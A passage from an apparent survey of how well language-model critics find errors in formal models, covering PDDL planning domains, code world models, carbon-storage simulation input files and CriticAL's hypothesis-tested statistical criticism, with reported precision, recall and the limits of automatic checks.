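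A validation program caught the syntax errors, and graduate students who knew PDDL caught the factual ones. GPT-4 then corrected all 59 errors when told in plain English what was wrong. Correcting the factual errors took 59 messages, because a person had to repeat one complaint and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. GPT-4 needed outside correction as an author, but the researchers did not ask it to look for errors itself, so the study did not test how well it would have done as a critic.

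Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write planning models from descriptions, then had human annotators and a language-model critic separately judge whether each one contained errors of meaning. Measured against the human verdicts, the critic's accuracy was 55.0%, its precision 56.2% and its recall 45.0%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10.

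The paper calls the judge only "the LLM" and does not give the number of planning models. However, the results would all fit a test with 20 flawed and 20 sound models:

| | Judge reports an error | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 9 | 11 |
| Sound model | 7 | 13 |

In that case the judge's false-alarm rate was 35%, not much lower than its recall. With only 40 models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 40% to 69%, so the judge could have been guessing or could have had moderate skill.

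The task was also harder than comparing two complete texts, because the descriptions in this benchmark deliberately leave out preconditions and effects. According to one description, an action "allows the robot to unlock a door" using a key of a specific shape, but a critic must infer from common sense that the robot has to be holding the key. Most of the errors Hu and colleagues found in generated models were missing preconditions or effects, and the errors that every system missed in Litvak's test on psychology papers were also omissions.

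### Newer models and inserted errors

Newer language models do much better at a related task. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) used 12 planning models from an international competition. Other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects in these planning models. Each language model saw only the damaged file and proposed edits. An edit counted as correct only if it was one of the known corrections.

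The researchers also checked the repaired files with test plans. Some plans had to reach the goal, and others had to fail at a particular step.

| Critic | Released | Precision | Recall | Test plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48% | 38% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 56% | 58% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| GLM 5.2, highest effort | June 2026 | 93% | 83% | 82% |
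| Conventional repair program | – | 69% | 41% | 100% |

The conventional program passes every test because it receives the test plans and searches for the smallest set of edits that satisfies them. It ignores the names of actions, so it often picks an edit that satisfies the tests but makes little sense. The language models can infer from the word "unlock" that a key should be involved. Even so, GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 6% of the tests for one of the 12 planning models.

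Giving the language models the test plans did not reliably help. With the plans, GLM 5.2's recall at its default setting fell from 82% to 70%, perhaps because the models had to work through many long plans by reasoning alone instead of running them. More reasoning had mixed effects. Without the test plans, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's recall from 76% to 89% but lowered its precision from 91% to 61%. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank the plausible repairs while a conventional program makes sure the tests pass.

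These scores probably overstate how well the language models would review a new planning model. All 12 files contained errors, and the researchers told the language models this in the prompt, so the test did not measure how often they report errors in correct files. The original files have been public for years, and the language models may have remembered them. The researchers also left out a planning model with deliberately misleading names, because they wanted to test whether language models could use names as clues. For example, the name "unlock" can help a language model notice a missing precondition, but names may not help it find a wrong number or a factor that the file never mentions.

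### Models that run but are wrong

Developers usually rely on automatic checks, which catch syntax errors much better than errors of meaning. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) concludes that language models also correct syntax well but are less reliable at correcting meaning. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that validators greatly improve the syntax of generated planning models but are of limited use unless the system also gathers knowledge about the domain.

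*CVE2AP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes planning models of cyberattacks and receives the planner's error messages as feedback. Its developers left out feedback on the planning models' meaning because existing methods mostly give a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 5, without identifying which part to correct.

A successful plan is weak evidence that the model behind it is right. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reports that wrong action definitions remained in successful trials when nothing exposed them. If a model omits the rule that a robot must hold an object before putting it down, a plan still works when the robot happens to pick the object up first, but the next plan may fail.

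*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the automatic checks can miss. Five language models wrote formal models of nine small games, and the researchers compared these with their own reference versions. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that the formal model ran and was internally consistent. Only 28 of those matched the reference exactly, even after the researchers allowed for different names. The most common difference was extra structure in the generated model.

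Not all of these differences are errors, because two people can formalise the same game at different levels of detail. A critic that treated every difference from the reference as a flaw would therefore raise false alarms. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference in 1 of 27 attempts and the older Llama 3.3 70B in 9, but Opus may have written more detailed models rather than worse ones.

Some world models are ordinary programs. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns written rules into code that calculates the next state. The system accepts the code if it runs safely and keeps declared conditions true, and a second model can also criticise the code. When a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, but none followed the rules in every case.

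One rule in tests by Schwoebel and colleagues adds a software bug for every four units of "debt", meaning postponed maintenance. A program that mistakenly added a bug for every three units would still run and would never produce a negative number of bugs, so only a comparison with the written rule would reveal the mistake. If the written rule were wrong about how bugs arise, the comparison would not reveal that error. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They train language models on examples from such programs, so a subtly wrong rule would produce consistently wrong training data.

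### A critic of carbon-storage simulations

A simulation calculates how a physical system changes over time, starting from an input file that describes it. Engineers use simulations to study whether carbon dioxide will stay underground after injection. The gas goes into a porous storage zone beneath a caprock, a layer that should let almost nothing through. The input file specifies the permeability of each layer (how easily fluid flows through it) and the rate and duration of the injection.

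Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (*Reliability by Architecture*, 2026) built a system that turns a written request into an input file for GEOS, an open-source simulator. A language model writes parts of the file, and conventional programs build the rest and check both the file and the results. The researchers separately tested an optional critic, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviewed the input file before the simulation.

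The researchers used 12 matched pairs of input files that had not been used to develop the system. Each pair had a valid file and a copy that contradicted one explicit requirement of the request. They chose requirements that the conventional checks did not cover, so both files in each pair passed those checks. They also set the required performance in advance.

| Measure | Required | Result | 95% interval |
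|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions identified | At least 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 75.8–100% |
| Valid files approved without edits or human review | At least 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1.5–35.4% |

The critic left the other 11 valid files unchanged and sent them to human review. It also failed the requirement to edit only the defect, because one of its accepted corrections changed an unrelated statistics-output setting. The researchers therefore excluded the critic from their main claims and switched it off in the main experiments.

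A critic can send a file to human review without having invented a flaw. The request may have left a choice open, or the critic may have been unsure whether two settings were compatible. Taverniers and colleagues do not report the reasons for the 11 referrals, so these could include hallucinated flaws, nitpicks and sensible questions. Whatever the reason, an engineer who hoped to skip the review still has to do it.

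The critic stopped all 12 defective files, which it could have done by sending every file to a person. But it also had to identify the particular contradiction, which it could not have done that way. It may therefore be useful for showing an engineer where to look, but it cannot decide which files are ready to run. Even at the upper end of the interval for its approval rate, about two-thirds of valid files would go to a person. If defective files were rare, nearly all the files it referred would be valid.

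The critic was less reliable at repair than at detection. Only 7 of its 12 proposed corrections passed the existing checks. In another experiment, the system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repair three files that had made the simulator stop with an error, and all three repairs worked. The error messages gave the rough location of each defect, and the researchers had chosen defects the system was designed to repair.

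### Errors that leave no trace in the results

A simulation can also run normally with a serious error in its input. Taverniers and colleagues inserted seven defects into a valid file, one at a time, and turned off the usual pre-run checks to see what the simulator and the checks on its results would catch by themselves. The critic took no part in this test.

| Inserted defect | Outcome |
|---|---|
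| Negative stiffness | Simulator stopped at the start |
| Impossible ratio of sideways to lengthwise strain | Simulator stopped at the start |
| Reference to a region that does not exist | Simulator stopped at the start |
| Incompatible stiffness values for the rock and its grains | Simulator stopped at the start |
| Pores taking up 180% of the rock's volume | Run finished, results failed the checks |
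| Negative density for the solid rock | Run finished, results passed |
| Caprock as permeable as the storage zone | Run finished, results passed |

The negative rock density passed because the check on the results tests the density of the fluid, not the rock. In normal use, an earlier check would reject it. The caprock error is harder to catch because the permeability is normal for rock and wrong only for that layer. The run's output matched that of the valid file over the simulated period, so even an expert studying the results might have found nothing odd.

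Catching this error requires comparing each layer with the request. One of the system's checks compares permeabilities, but it passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, even if that value belongs to a different layer.

A check on conservation of mass also failed to detect a wrong injection schedule. One request called for injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. During development, the system produced files that specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second without stopping. At 5 kilograms per second for the whole period, the site would receive more than six times the requested amount. The simulated increase in stored gas still equalled the amount injected, so the check passed. The researchers then added checks that compare the injection rate, dates and stored amount with the request, and five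 later runs passed them all.

These errors all contradict the request, so a careful reader with both texts could find them. But if a geological survey missed a fault running through the caprock, the request would describe an intact seal and the input file would match it. The simulation could conserve mass throughout the run and pass every check, even though the real site might leak. Taverniers and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether the simulated scenarios fit the practical problem.

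A flawed simulation may still give some correct results, so critics need to do more than recognise that it is flawed. In the faulty-simulator test by Hwang and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's initial mistakes came from rejecting correct recommendations.

### Testing a criticism against data

A statistical model describes how data arise, including the role of chance. For example, the number of accidents per day at a road junction is often modelled with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the daily counts equals their mean. If accidents cluster on icy days, the real variance will be higher than the model allows.

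Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, designed a critic that has to support each objection with a test of this kind. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads the statistical model, written as a program, and a description of the dataset and its columns. It does not see the data.
2. It proposes test statistics, each of which reduces a whole dataset to one number. It writes them as short Python functions. For the accident model, it might propose the variance divided by the mean.
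3. The system generates many artificial datasets from the fitted statistical model and calculates each statistic on all of them. The results form the null distribution, the range of values to expect if the model is right.
4. The system calculates the same statistics on the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose statistic is at least as high as the real one.
5. Because several statistics give several chances of a false alarm, the system corrects each p-value for their number. It keeps a criticism only if the corrected value is below a chosen threshold.
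6. A language model explains each surviving criticism in plain English.

With m artificial datasets and n statistics, the p-value for statistic T and its corrected value are

p = (number of artificial datasets with T ≥ T of the real data) / m

corrected p = min(1, n·p).

Suppose the real accident counts have a variance 2.5 times their mean, while the ratio never exceeds 1.2 in 5,000 artificial datasets. The p-value is below 1 in 5,000. If the critic proposed 24 statistics, the corrected p-value is below 24/5,000, or about 0.5%, so the criticism is still significant at the 1% threshold. Without the correction, testing 24 independent statistics at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm for 21% of sound models.

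This procedure protects against hallucinated flaws even if the language model has poor judgement. A statistic based on an imaginary problem will usually have similar values in the real and artificial data, so the test discards it. The number of real flaws found still depends on the language model's skill, because the system can only detect discrepancies that the proposed statistics measure.

### What CriticAL found

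Li and colleagues first compared CriticAL with an ordinary language-model critic on artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In these data, the radon level depended on the floor of the house and the amount of uranium. The statistical model they asked the critics to review used only uranium. The dataset also had columns for county and soil, which sounded relevant but had no effect.

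Each method produced 20 critiques. The ordinary critic saw the data and the statistical model's predictions, but mostly recommended general extensions. When another language model used this advice to revise the statistical model, it often added every available column. CriticAL discarded 15 of its critiques. In four of the remaining five, it correctly pointed out that radon varied by floor. In the fifth, it correctly noted that the statistical model got the range of radon levels wrong, but did not identify the cause.

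In a second experiment, the researchers generated data from known distributions and paired them with either the right model or one that lacked an important feature. For example, one model assumed a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare, when the data contained many of them. The researchers used six kinds of pair, with 20 datasets for each. CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At any false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more of the real discrepancies than a standard check of the mean and variance did.

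Unlike any model of a real situation, the sound models in this experiment were exactly right. With enough data, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter. CriticAL is therefore better at avoiding hallucinated flaws than trivial ones, and someone still has to decide whether a statistically significant discrepancy affects the model's intended use.

Li and colleagues also applied CriticAL to 36 pairs of real datasets and expert-written models from a public collection. Language-model judges found its critiques more transparent than an ordinary critic's about 97% of the time and more useful for revising the model about 76% of the time. Three doctoral students with expertise in statistics largely agreed with the judges on a sample of ten pairs.

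CriticAL's critiques also helped a language model improve the experts' models. The revised model predicted left-out data better than the original, by more than two standard errors, on 82% of the datasets. The researchers kept the best of several revisions, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with a single revision. CriticAL did better than a critic that saw only the statistical model on 53% of the datasets and worse on 29%. The published percentages are consistent with 17 datasets, which would mean CriticAL did better on nine and worse on five.

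Some of CriticAL's mistakes came from not seeing the data. In one case, the statistical model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative, and CriticAL did not give good advice on transforming the data. In other cases, CriticAL found a real problem, but the language model that revised the program made a coding error.

With this method, a critic can find a model's mistake about the world even if the description contains the same mistake. Comparing the two texts would not reveal that mistake. But the method needs data from the modelled situation. Twenty years of ordinary weather data may not show that a flood model is wrong about the worst storm in a century, and a new kind of machine has no operating data. Data can also show a discrepancy but not its cause. If the radon dataset had not recorded the floor, CriticAL could have found that radon varied too much but could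 not have tested whether the floor explained it.

### Large models and missing factors

All these tests used small models or small changes. Guan and colleagues' largest planning model had 22 actions, and Hu and colleagues excluded models with more than 20 actions or 40 predicates (the basic statements that can be true or false). Djaffal and colleagues compared their games only over the first three moves. The carbon-storage files describe complicated physics, but each defective file contradicted only one requirement.

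A model of a power grid or an economy would have many parts written by different people, and two parts could each be reasonable but rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, one part might assume that gas-fired power stations can always cover a shortage of wind power, while another assumes that the gas supply can fail in cold weather. A critic that reviewed each part separately would miss the conflict. These tests do not measure how often a critic with access to the whole model would find such conflicts.

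They also reveal little about whether critics can find factors missing from both the model and its description. The critic of carbon-storage files only had to find where the files contradicted explicit requirements. The planning models were correct before they were damaged, so the missing parts usually fitted names that were still in the file. CriticAL did find a missing factor, but it was one of four columns in the dataset.

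Djaffal and colleagues have designed, but not yet run, a test of how well a language-model critic finds omissions and unsupported additions in generated formal models. People would read a description of a situation and list the features that a model of it must, may or must not include. The researchers would then measure the critic's precision and recall against those lists.

In one scenario, a robot arranges the seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate men and women. A good list would include the host, the venue and the conflict between their wishes. But the people who write the lists work only from the description. If it doesn't mention that a guest uses a wheelchair, the need for an accessible table may be missing from both the model and the answer key.

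Researchers could test whether critics find omitted factors by using old models whose omissions came to light only after something went wrong. Barkallah and colleagues similarly collected mathematics papers that were later corrected. The critic would receive the model and its description as they stood before the failure. The researchers would have to choose failures that were not described in the critic's training data.
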